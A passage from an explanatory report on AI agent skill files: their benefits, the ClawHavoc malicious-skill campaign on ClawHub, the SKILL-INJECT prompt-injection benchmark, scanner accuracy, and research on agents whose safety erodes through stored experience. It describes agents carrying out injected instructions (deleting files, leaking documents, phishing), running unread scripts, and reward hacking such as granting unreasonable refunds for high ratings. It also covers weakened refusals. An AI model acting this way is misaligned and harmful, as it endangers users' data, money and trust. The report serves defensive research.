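The benefit also varied by subject. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues think this is because models saw fewer specialised scientific procedures in training. Shorter skills also helped more, with those of standard length adding 21.5 points and the most comprehensive ones adding 0.7. However, each task had its own skills, so the long ones may have come with tasks where skills were less useful.

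With skills, pass rates fell on 16 of 84 tasks in the first version, in one case by 39.3 points. In the revised version they fell on 13 of 87, by at most 7.4 points, which is 4 fewer successes in 54 attempts and could easily be chance. Li and colleagues compared the runs and found that some skills prescribed an unnecessarily complicated method, replaced a better one that the model would otherwise have used, or relied on software that the agent couldn't debug.

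### Where skills fail

In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (August 2026), Jiang, Huang and colleagues looked for the point at which a skill fails. They collected records of successful and failed attempts at benchmark tasks and turned them into two kinds of guidance, workflow memory (a cleaned-up record of the steps) and a skill distilled from the same records. They then compared 528 sets of three runs: one with no guidance, one with workflow memory and one with a skill. A language model classified each run by its main reason for success or failure.

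| Result | No guidance | Workflow memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 59.1% | 55.9% | 61.9% |
| Environment set up incorrectly | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Time ran out | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Wrong algorithm | 8.3% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Result never checked by running it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Skill misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The form of the guidance mattered: skills beat workflow memory by about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4), even though both came from the same records. Workflow memory kept failed attempts and detours, and agents that used it ran out of time more often. Skills beat no guidance by less than 3 points. They nearly eliminated setup errors but did little to prevent wrong algorithms or unchecked results.

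How well a distilled skill works also depends on which past attempts it is made from and whether its creator knows which of them failed. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, Codex succeeded in 59% of attempts without guidance, 75% with skills made from five successful attempts, and 52% with skills made from five failed ones. With skills made from three successes and two failures, Gemini CLI succeeded in 75% of attempts when the skill's creator could see the outcomes and 40% when it couldn't, compared with 50% without guidance. The skills appear to have been made from earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

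Agents also misapplied or ignored the skill in 10% of the runs that included one, for example by following a step whose assumptions no longer held. The invoice skill could fail this way if Halden Paper sent a credit note. An assistant that followed the steps mechanically would work out a due date and promise payment, even though the supplier owed the money.

In 65.7% of cases, the model that classified the runs judged that a skill helped by giving the agent a reliable procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks. It judged that the skill helped mainly by supplying knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5%. This is consistent with the skills being made from agents' own attempts, which can't contain much that no agent had discovered. It is weaker evidence about skills written by human experts, and SkillsBench's large gains in natural science suggest that knowledge can matter more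 in those skills.

To study retrieval, Jiang, Huang and colleagues gave agents between 5 and 100 skills, always including the correct ones for the task. When an agent only had to choose skills, without doing the task, 70% of its choices were correct with 5 skills available and 64% with 100. Skills on similar subjects were harder to tell apart than unrelated ones.

When agents worked on the tasks, the share of the skills they used that were correct fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. An agent that opened all 100 skills would score 3% on a task with three correct ones, so in many runs the agents probably read a large part of the collection. This undermines the savings from staged loading, and agents may read a malicious skill even if its description doesn't match the task well. But success rates didn't fall, perhaps because related skills were also useful. They averaged 36% with 5 skills and 39% with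 100.

A skill can also lose some of its value when it moves to another runtime. Without skills, Opus 4.7 had almost the same pass rate on SkillsBench in Claude Code and in OpenHands, an open-source runtime. With the same curated skills, it gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands. The open standard lets both runtimes read the folder, but their other instructions and tools affect how well the model uses it.

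### Whose instructions, and whose permissions

The standard defines what a skill folder contains but barely specifies how much authority its instructions have. Willison called the standard "heavily under-specified". An author can add a name or organisation to the header, but the format doesn't include a way to verify it. It also has no rule for what the model should do when a skill's instructions conflict with the user's or the developer's.

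A skill's description is usually in the system prompt, while its instructions often arrive as a tool result, which has less authority. To make the model follow the instructions anyway, the developer adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to load and use matching skills. That line applies to every skill on the list, whether the finance department wrote it or someone downloaded it from a public catalogue.

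The Agent Skills guide for developers also recommends protecting loaded skills when the runtime shortens a long conversation, because an agent that loses its instructions can perform worse without any visible error. The same protection would keep a malicious skill's text complete, while the user's warning from an hour earlier might survive only in a summary.

If two skills have the same name, by convention the one in the project folder overrides the one in the user's personal folder. If the manager opened a contractor's project that contained its own "supplier-invoices" skill, the assistant might use the contractor's procedure instead of the manager's. The guide suggests loading project skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted, but the standard doesn't require this.

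A script's permissions depend on where the agent runs it. Anthropic's documentation from December 2025 says that skills have no network access when developers use them through its API. In the Claude app, network access depends on the settings. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. A script that tried to send the company's invoices to a stranger would fail through the API but could succeed in Claude Code.

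An experimental header field called allowed-tools lets a skill's author list tools that the skill can use with prior approval. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code has described the field as restricting the model to the listed tools while the skill is active, and letting it use them without asking for permission. This can reduce risk for a skill that only reads files. But because the skill's author writes the list, a user who installs a skill without checking this field may unknowingly let the model use tools without asking. Support for the field varies between runtimes, so an author can't rely on it to limit what a skill can do.

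The finance employee writes the skill, the manager makes the request, and the assistant acts with the access the company has given it. If the assistant can schedule payments, anyone who can edit SKILL.md may be able to influence where the money goes, even without access to the bank account. A company therefore has reason to control changes to the skill as carefully as changes to its payment software.

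Anthropic advises users to treat a skill like software they are installing and to check all its files, including scripts and images. A check at installation isn't always enough, because a skill that fetches a web page each time it runs can become harmful if someone later changes the page.

Jones leaves open whether a runtime should automatically trust skills from an MCP server that the user has connected. In her example, a payment company provides a skill for issuing refunds, and its customer has a skill listing who must approve them. The agent needs both, and the customer's approval rule should take priority, but the runtime has no standard way to determine that.

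GitHub gives administrators some control over which skills their employees can use. Administrators can block a package, install it automatically, or restrict employees to approved catalogues, and they can separately approve or block MCP servers. After an approved package is installed, the model still has to determine how much weight to give its instructions.

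## Early to mid 2026: malicious skills in public registries

GitHub's controls suit companies that have an administrator to decide which skills are safe. Many other people install skills from a skill registry, a public catalogue where almost anyone can publish. They are then running a stranger's software with their agent's access to files and email. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which the security team Cato CTRL hid ransomware behind a skill for making GIFs. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read files, download code and open network connections without asking again. Liu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for this mismatch between what users approve and what a skill does. By the end of January 2026, criminals were publishing hundreds of malicious skills.

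### OpenClaw and ClawHub

Their main target was OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers. The Hacker News (2026) gives its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, which still appear in some security reports. Cisco's *I run OpenClaw at home — that's exactly why we built DefenseClaw* (2026), a product announcement from 23 March, shows how much access people give the agent. The writer uses it to plan his children's schedules and has connected it to his email and calendar. According to Cisco, Peter Steinberger released the first version only in November 2025.

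ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry. According to the security company Snyk (2026), publishing a skill there in early February required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. ClawHub had no security review and no code signing, and OpenClaw didn't isolate skills from the rest of the computer by default. An installed skill could use everything the agent could, including the command line, stored passwords, messaging accounts and the agent's memory. Daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 in early February.

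### The ClawHavoc campaign

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The security company Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi published the report in the agent's voice. A human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

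Koi attributed 335 of the 341 skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Each skill appeared to do something useful, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. Its documentation required the user to first install a helper program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals passwords, browser data, chat logs and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

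Many of the disguises were aimed at cryptocurrency traders, but 17 skills claimed to connect the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and other office tools. Another 29 had names resembling "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped it. The six skills outside the campaign worked differently. Two of them offered a working search of a prediction market, but the search code contained a backdoor that gave the attacker control of the computer. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, where users keep credentials, to an outside address.

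These findings show what the skills would have done, but not how many people installed them or lost anything. Snyk says it doesn't assume every malicious skill led to a successful attack.

Deleting a malicious skill didn't always undo its changes. Unit 42 found skills that posed as automatic updaters and scheduled a recurring job on the computer, so the attacker's connection survived the deletion. Snyk advises users to check the agent's memory files too, since a malicious skill can change them.

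### ClawHub's response

Koi gave ClawHub's security team a full list of the skills it had found. According to a timeline by Secure Blink, OpenClaw's creator added a feature for reporting suspicious skills around 2 or 3 February. On 5 February, Snyk found that eight skills it had confirmed as malicious were still available. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824. Some of the new ones posed as security scanners.

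Unit 42 says the early findings led ClawHub to work with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, to screen published skills. This was a bigger change than the reporting feature, which relies on users noticing something wrong. But a later benchmark showed that VirusTotal's results depend heavily on the kind of attack.

### Why the counts differ

Published estimates of how many skills are affected range from about 2% to more than a third. The table includes the figure from Cisco's announcement and *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of ClawHub that used a standard list of security risks for language models.

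| Source | Skills examined | Result | Method of confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from skills.rest and SkillsMP, December 2025 | 8,126 with a vulnerability (26.1%) | Automatic, with accuracy measured on 200 hand-labelled skills |
| Koi, start of February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious (11.9%) | A researcher validated each one |
| Snyk, early February | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub | 1,467 with any security flaw (36.8%) | Automatic |
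| Snyk, same audit | 3,984 | 534 with a critical flaw (13.4%) | Automatic |
| Snyk, same audit | 3,984 | 76 malicious (1.9%) | People reviewed flagged skills |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | 49 likely malicious (1.9%) | Audit against the list of risks |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 malicious (about 7.7%) | Not described for the update |
| Cisco, March | Not stated | More than 800 malicious ("roughly 20 percent") | Not stated |

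Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, neither of which was ClawHub. They analysed the 31,132 left after removing duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and skills whose files had disappeared. They use "vulnerability" broadly, to cover deliberate attacks, careless programming and practices that could be dangerous even if the author meant no harm. For example, a skill counts as vulnerable if it doesn't specify which version of another program it needs, because it might then install a malicious update.

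Liu and colleagues rate the patterns in 5.2% of skills as severe and say these strongly suggest malicious intent. However, the severe patterns include reading environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, and downloading a script from the web and running it. Ordinary software does both, and they acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish malice from negligence. The study could also undercount malicious skills, because the 7,353 skills whose files had disappeared may have included many malicious ones that someone had already removed.

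Snyk's 36.8% is similarly broad, and includes skills that contain an exposed password or read web content. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills, and its scanner found prompt injection in 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub. These results don't support the claims in Snyk's headline that all 1,467 skills in the 36.8% are "malicious payloads" and that 36% of skills contain prompt injection.

The gap between Koi's 341 and Snyk's 76 is harder to explain, because the two companies examined much the same registry within a few days of each other. In a technical report, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Snyk's Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues say they scanned a saved copy of ClawHub, manually confirmed flagged skills and probably undercounted the total. Their scanner flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, or about 430, so it may have detected much of the ClawHavoc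 campaign without anyone confirming those skills one by one. Koi could identify a whole campaign because the skills in it used nearly identical tactics.

Cisco's 20% doesn't match Koi's figures. Koi's 824 skills made up about 7.7% of the registry at the time. Eight hundred skills would be 20% of a registry of about 4,000, which was roughly ClawHub's size when Snyk scanned it. Cisco may have combined a count from mid-February with the registry's size from the start of the month, but it doesn't give a source. Another Cisco post cites Koi's 11.9% instead.

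Koi's first audit is the strongest of these counts for malicious skills on ClawHub, because it covered the whole registry and a person checked every result. But it describes one week in which one campaign was very active, so it is weak evidence of the risk on ClawHub later in the year or in other registries.

### What the malicious skills contained

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing platforms. Of these, 86.3% used dependency impersonation, in which a skill claims to need a trustworthy-looking program that is really malware. One cryptocurrency-theft campaign dominated the collection, and two accounts had published 81% of the skills. A small number attacked the agent itself, for example by changing its identity or how it prioritizes instructions.

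Guo and colleagues found almost no prompt injection in these skills, whereas Snyk found it in 91% of its 76 skills. Much of this disagreement probably comes from how they label attacks. Snyk counts deceptive instructions outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, and its scanner gave that label to a fake prerequisite in one skill. Guo and colleagues classify fake prerequisites as dependency impersonation, although they also use one to illustrate prompt injection. Both groups agree that attackers used most of these skills to get conventional malware onto a computer. To do that, an attacker only needs the user or the agent to follow an installation step.

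A collection from so few publishers can't show how well scanners would detect other attacks. Guo and colleagues therefore generated 3,214 more malicious skills by adding known kinds of attack to harmless ones. They varied the malicious behaviour, its place in the skill, and whether it was in the code, in the written instructions or split between them, which gave 108 types of attack. They had a real coding agent load each skill in an isolated environment and kept only the skills whose harmful behaviour occurred. Attacks through code passed this check 94.5% of the time and attacks through instructions 75.8%, perhaps because a model can decline an instruction but code does the same thing whenever it runs.

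### Skill-Inject: harmful instructions among useful ones

ClawHavoc's skills were malicious from the start, but an attacker could also add a few lines to a skill that people already use. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents follow such additions. The benchmark uses 23 skills for work such as document editing, machine learning, payments and healthcare. It pairs 71 harmful additions with ordinary user requests to make 202 tests.

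Thirty of the additions are harmful in any context. They direct the agent to delete the user's files, encrypt them for ransom or send phishing emails to the user's contacts. Whether the other 41 are harmful depends on context. One, in a skill for making presentations, tells the agent to back up every edited file to a central server. The agent should comply if the company runs that server, but would be leaking documents if a stranger runs it.

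The office's invoice skill might include a step that sends a copy of each invoice to an outside bookkeeper. The assistant can judge that step only if it knows whether the company has hired the bookkeeper. The text of the instruction is the same either way, so reading it more carefully doesn't help.

Training a model to ignore instructions in emails and other data does little to protect against malicious skills, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. It has to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

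To remove the ambiguity, Schmotz and colleagues ran each context-dependent test in three ways: with no relevant policy in the system prompt, with a policy that prohibited the action, and with a policy that permitted it. Carrying out the action was a clear failure in the second case and correct in the third. They tested 12 models in their makers' own runtimes (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI). Another language model examined the agent's output, files and command history to determine whether the agent had done the user's task and whether it had done the attacker's.

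The table shows how often 11 of the models carried out the added instruction. The last column shows the share of user tasks completed when there was no policy.

| Model | Plainly harmful | Context-dependent, no policy | Context-dependent, prohibited | Context-dependent, permitted | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% | 77.9% |
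| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | – | 64.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% | 83.1% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% | 96.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% | 87.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 36.7% | 33.1% | 57.6% | 81.6% |
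| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 37.4% | 41.0% | 58.3% | 70.7% |

GPT-4, the twelfth model, followed the fewest added instructions but completed the fewest tasks, because many of the skills were too long for it to read. For context-dependent instructions without a policy, the paper's text gives a range from 41% for Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash, which is higher than the range in its table of results. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

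A reliable agent would follow few prohibited instructions and nearly all permitted ones, but none of the models did both. Gemini 3 Flash carried out 85.6% of permitted actions but also 56.8% of prohibited ones. Opus 4.5 carried out few prohibited actions but even fewer permitted ones, because it often treated the policy that permitted the action as part of an attack. Haiku 4.5 followed the fewest instructions in most conditions but completed fewer of the user's tasks. GPT-5.2 resisted most of these attacks and still did its work.

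The wording of the policies may have affected these results. Schmotz and colleagues began every policy with a statement that some of the actions described might seem ambiguous but were necessary. That statement is confusing when it comes before a prohibition, and may have weakened the prohibition.

An attacker could succeed more often than the single-attempt figures imply. When Schmotz and colleagues put a plainly harmful instruction in five different places in a skill, at least one placement worked in 66.7% of cases with Sonnet 4.5 and 19.4% with Opus 4.5. These percentages come from a smaller set of instructions than the table's figures, so the two aren't directly comparable. A popular skill in a registry gives an attacker many attempts, one for each time an agent uses it.

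Putting the harmful action in a script also made it more likely to succeed. With a script instead of written instructions alone, the success rate was 71.8% rather than 53.8% for context-dependent actions, and 62.8% rather than 53.7% for plainly harmful ones. In many cases the model ran the script without reading it.

Attackers also did better when they controlled a skill's description, which loads before the rest of the skill. When a policy prohibited the action, adding a sentence to the description raised the attack success rate from 26.1% to 43.7%, averaged over three models.

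All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist these attacks better. But Schmotz and colleagues used fairly simple attacks and didn't tailor them to a particular model, which a determined attacker would do.

### Neither code nor prompt

A malware scanner checks code for dangerous operations, and a prompt-injection detector checks text for suspicious commands, so each can assess only part of a skill. In what Guo and colleagues call a mixed attack, the instructions direct the agent to prepare a file, and a script then uses that file to do harm. Neither the instructions nor the script has to look malicious on its own. Even a scanner that checks both must take the skill's purpose into account, since sending invoices to an outside address may be normal for a bookkeeping skill but not for a weather skill.

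A scanner's recall is the share of bad skills that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged skills that are bad. In the test by Liu and colleagues, 63 of 200 skills were vulnerable. Their scanner flagged 60 skills, 52 of them correctly, so its recall was 82.5% (52/63) and its precision was 86.7% (52/60). Four of the eight false alarms were legitimate security tools, which need access to sensitive parts of a computer.

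The table compares that scanner with Snyk's and with three of the seven language models that Schmotz and colleagues asked whether they would recommend a skill.

| Scanner | Bad skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillScan (Liu and colleagues) | 82.5% | 5.8% |
| Critical-level detectors (Snyk) | 90–100% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 as judge (Schmotz and colleagues) | 95.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge (Schmotz and colleagues) | 89.7% | 11.8% |
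| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as judge (Schmotz and colleagues) | 64.7% | 1.5% |

Snyk measured its scanner's rates itself, using an easy test. The malicious skills were 76 that the scanner had flagged and Snyk had then confirmed, so skills that the scanner missed couldn't lower its recall. The harmless skills were the 100 most-used on another registry, skills.sh, and are probably better made than average.

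Opus 4.5 also rejected every skill whose added instruction a company policy had explicitly permitted, so its results are less good than they look. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 63.2% of those skills but raised more false alarms about unmodified ones.

A low false-alarm rate can still create a lot of review work. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 100 of them are malicious. At Opus 4.5's rates, a scan would correctly flag about 96 and wrongly flag about 290, so three out of four flagged skills would be harmless. Someone would have to review every flagged skill, or the registry would block hundreds of honest authors.

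Guo and colleagues ran 12 detection tools on their 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The strongest tool designed for skills detected 98.4% of attacks through code, but a much smaller share of prompt injections and of attacks that try to control the agent. No skill-specific tool had an F1 score above 88.6%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low. Tools designed for software packages or for prompt injection did worse, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills. Combining tools didn't solve the problem, because no combination could relate a skill's code to its instructions.

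Guo and colleagues tested VirusTotal, the service that ClawHub chose. It ranked at the top on the skills they had collected from the wild but near the bottom on the wider benchmark, and its recall differed by 66 percentage points between sets of skills. An antivirus service is well suited to detecting known malware, which ClawHavoc distributed, but it offers much less protection against a skill whose instructions to the agent are harmful.

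### Content that changes after approval

Even an accurate scan only shows what a skill was like when it was scanned. An attacker could take over an honest author's account and publish a harmful update, which a registry can catch by scanning every new version. Rescanning new versions doesn't help with the risk Anthropic warned about, where a skill fetches a web page that someone later changes.

Suppose the finance department approves an invoice skill on 1 June. One step tells the assistant to read the current tax rules on the author's website. On 20 June, someone adds a false instruction about payments to that page. The skill's files haven't changed, so a new scan of the folder would give the same result, but the assistant now reads the false instruction.

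Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, and 21% of the malicious ones, depend on outside content that can control what they do. Their main example is a skill from Moltbook, a social network for agents. The skill runs every few hours without supervision and includes instructions to fetch new versions of its own files from Moltbook's server. The site's operator could therefore change the behaviour of every agent that uses the skill, without any review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't report that anyone has used this for an attack.

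Cisco's DefenseClaw software is designed to keep checking after a skill is installed. Cisco says it inspects every message that enters or leaves an OpenClaw agent and can block a skill in under two seconds. The announcement includes no test of how many attacks the software detects or how often it blocks something harmless.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise skill authors to put everything a skill needs in its folder and leave updates to the registry, so that the agent runs what a reviewer checked. This works for instructions and code, but it can't cover the 17.7% of ClawHub skills that fetch other people's content, such as web pages or social media posts, because many of them exist to bring the agent something new. Even if an honest author writes such a skill and a careful administrator approves it, the agent can still read an attacker's instructions in a page it fetches.

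## 2025 and 2026: agents that learn from their own work, and safety loss without an attacker

An agent can write its own skills instead of getting them from a registry, by drawing lessons from tasks it has finished. Voyager did this in Minecraft in 2023, and by 2025 researchers had built agents that did it while browsing the web and writing software. No stranger supplies these skills, which removes the most obvious danger of a public registry. But three studies from 2025 and 2026 found that agents can become less safe as experience accumulates in their memory, even when nobody is attacking them.

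### From a finished task to a stored lesson

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a memory system that stores short lessons instead of full records or programs. One round of learning goes as follows:

1. The runtime embeds the new task and finds the most similar past task. It adds the lessons from that task to the system prompt and tells the model to consider whether each one is useful before acting.
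2. The agent attempts the task.
3. The same model reads the request and the record of the attempt, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. It has no answer key.
4. The model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. After a success it explains why the attempt worked, and after a failure it explains how to avoid the mistake.
5. The runtime adds the lessons to the store, along with the task and the record of the attempt. It doesn't merge or delete anything.

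The prompt for step 4 tells the model to leave out particular websites and requests so that the lesson is useful in more situations. This also makes a bad lesson more harmful. After answering Halden Paper, the office assistant might store the lesson "Take payment terms from the supplier's most recent email." Because the lesson doesn't mention Halden, the assistant could apply it to emails from any supplier, or from a fraudster posing as one.

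The lessons helped agents finish more tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5% of tasks without memory and 48.8% with ReasoningBank, and its average number of steps fell from 9.7 to 8.3. The completion rate rose by 7.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. The rate reached 53.0% when the agent attempted each task five times and compared the attempts before writing its lessons.

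On those shopping tasks, the model's labels of success and failure were correct only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found that results were similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%, and best with perfect labels. Wrong labels therefore seem to reduce the agent's later successes only slightly. But the experiment counted completed tasks, so it doesn't show whether lessons from mislabelled attempts made the agent less careful.

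### Skills compiled from verified traces

Zep, the company behind the Graphiti memory graph, now sells a service that writes skills with more checks. *Learning by Doing*, by Zep staff (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains how the service turns traces into skill folders in the Agent Skills format. A trace is the record of one attempt at a task, with its events in order and its reported outcome.

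1. The runtime records the trace, and someone or something reports whether the task succeeded.
2. A language model summarises the trace and cites an event for each claim. Ordinary code deletes any claim that it can't match to an event.
3. A model called the Reflector reads traces of the same kind of task and proposes a new skill or a change to an old one. It cites events again and replaces names and other details with placeholders. It can use failed attempts to describe what goes wrong, but not to support a step in the procedure.
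4. Scanners look for private data and for instructions that came from a tool's output.
5. A second model, the Curator, checks whether the cited events support each claim, and compares the proposal with existing skills.
6. If the skill passes the remaining checks, the service releases it. A customer can require a person to approve each skill, but automatic approval is the default because waiting for a reviewer would delay the benefit.

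"Verified" in this system describes who confirmed the outcome. An agent's own report of success counts as weak evidence. Strong verification must come from a tool, an authorised person or an outside system such as a test suite. Only strongly verified successes can support a new skill. The service checks the verifier's identity, but Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the result is true. The service also doesn't run a new skill before releasing it, since that would require access to each customer's tools. Customers can run their own tests and make them a condition of release.

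Verifying an outcome may also reveal little about how the agent reached it. Suppose the company registers its mail program as a verifier, and the program confirms that Halden Paper received the assistant's reply. This strongly verifies that the reply arrived, even if the assistant promised payment on the fraudster's 7-day terms. The Reflector can cite the email with the false terms, and the Curator can correctly confirm that the assistant read and relied on that email. "Take the terms from the latest email" could then become a skill with a citation for every step.

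After release, the service ranks a skill by how well its description matches the request, multiplied by a search weight:

w = (k · n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

Here n is the number of separate tasks that support the skill, counting a task and its retries once. t is the number of times the skill has been used with a strongly verified result, s is the number of those uses that succeeded, and k sets how much the original evidence counts compared with later use. If k is 4, a skill based on one task starts at 0.5. Four verified successes raise it to 0.75, and four verified failures lower it to 0.25.

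Chalef and colleagues tested their company's service for making skills from an agent's work. They had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt the tasks in three benchmarks of office work and customer service, then gave the resulting skills to three cheaper models. The cheaper models' pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points, mostly on tasks that Opus had solved. The models were tested on the same tasks from which the skills had been made, so the main result shows that one model can reuse another's solution, not that the skills help with new problems. This may partly explain why the result looks so much better than SkillsBench's, where skills that agents wrote for themselves before attempting a task lowered their scores.

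### Learning in text or in weights

None of these systems changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The alternative, fine-tuning, does change them by continuing the training on records of the agent's successful work. In *SimSkill*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that knowledge in weights is hard to inspect, correct in one place, trace to its evidence or move to another model. People can read and edit written skills, and different models can share them.

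The difference between stored skills and fine-tuning is clearest when data is deleted. If a customer deletes a trace from Zep's service, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable at once, and the service schedules a repair. Reviewers can also restore an earlier version of a skill. Fine-tuning has no simple equivalent, because a single example can affect many weights, with no record of which ones.

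Some evidence suggests that written skills can also perform as well as fine-tuning. In a text-based game of household tasks, Chalef and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, skills from its own runs. Its improvement was similar to or greater than another group's published results for continuous fine-tuning, but the study did not directly test both methods.

Reversibility also matters for safety, because a developer who finds a harmful memory can remove it and go back to the original model. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested language models that had trained themselves on data they generated, and found that all of them had become less safe. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. In a separate experiment with stored experiences, none of the models behaved unsafely when the researchers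 left the memory out.

The advantages of text depend on someone reading it. SimSkill taught itself to use a traffic simulator, and in about 80 hours it wrote 150 skills and 153 pages of background knowledge, or one new skill or page about every 16 minutes, not counting revisions. After every ten changes, another routine merges duplicates, repairs broken links and removes outdated skills. The same model family that wrote the text can do this maintenance, but then it's possible that no one has read the result.

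The SimSkill agent was supposed to send each solution to a separate critic before drawing lessons from it. During development, however, the process often stopped once the agent reported a successful run, and the critic never saw the solution. Untested experience could therefore enter the memory unnoticed. Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding reminders to the agent's written instructions. In their tests, SimSkill's memory raised success rates by up to 25 percentage points, but it didn't help every model.

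A procedure can also lose the evidence that justified it. Zep keeps citations in a version for human reviewers but not in the version that agents receive. Suppose the assistant once caught a fraudulent change of bank details, and the service turned that into the step "Telephone the supplier before changing an account number." An employee who finds the step in a copied skill folder can't see that it came from an attempted fraud and may delete it to save time. Conversely, a workaround for a software fault can stay in the procedure long after someone has fixed the fault.

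### Fewer refusals after programming work

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for an agent's self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. In their main experiment on memory, an agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through real software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then added these strategies to its context and asked it for harmful code.

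The agent refused 99.4% of the requests before it had the strategies and 54.4% after. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in harm. The result comes from one model and one set of strategies.

A second experiment tested whether agents would copy behaviour that had earned good ratings, even when it no longer served the user. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one case, an agent whose memory favoured calming patients told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. They call this deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent pursues the rating instead of the purpose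 behind it.

They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leading models behaved unsafely in more than 60% of cases, with GPT-5 lowest and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest. The researchers wrote the histories to contain a misleading pattern, so the figures measure how readily models follow such a pattern, not how often one would develop in ordinary use.

In one longer simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 requests, and researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Zep's search weight could reinforce the same mistake if a company recorded customer ratings as verification, because each refund would count as another success.

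Learned code can cause similar trouble. Shao and colleagues tested agents on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless but might lead the agent to write and store a tool, such as unpacking a compressed archive. The second was similar, but security mattered, for instance because the archive was designed to write files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of attempts at the second task were unsafe, either because the stored tool had a flaw or because the agent skipped a check before using a sound tool.

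### Harmless experience and harmful requests

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) looked more closely at why stored experience weakens refusals. The agents in the study learned only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated home, and then faced harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of those requests that an agent carried out, as judged by GPT-4o.

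They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four sizes of Qwen3. In one setting, the agents used a fixed collection of experience from an earlier system, Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from past work. The attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

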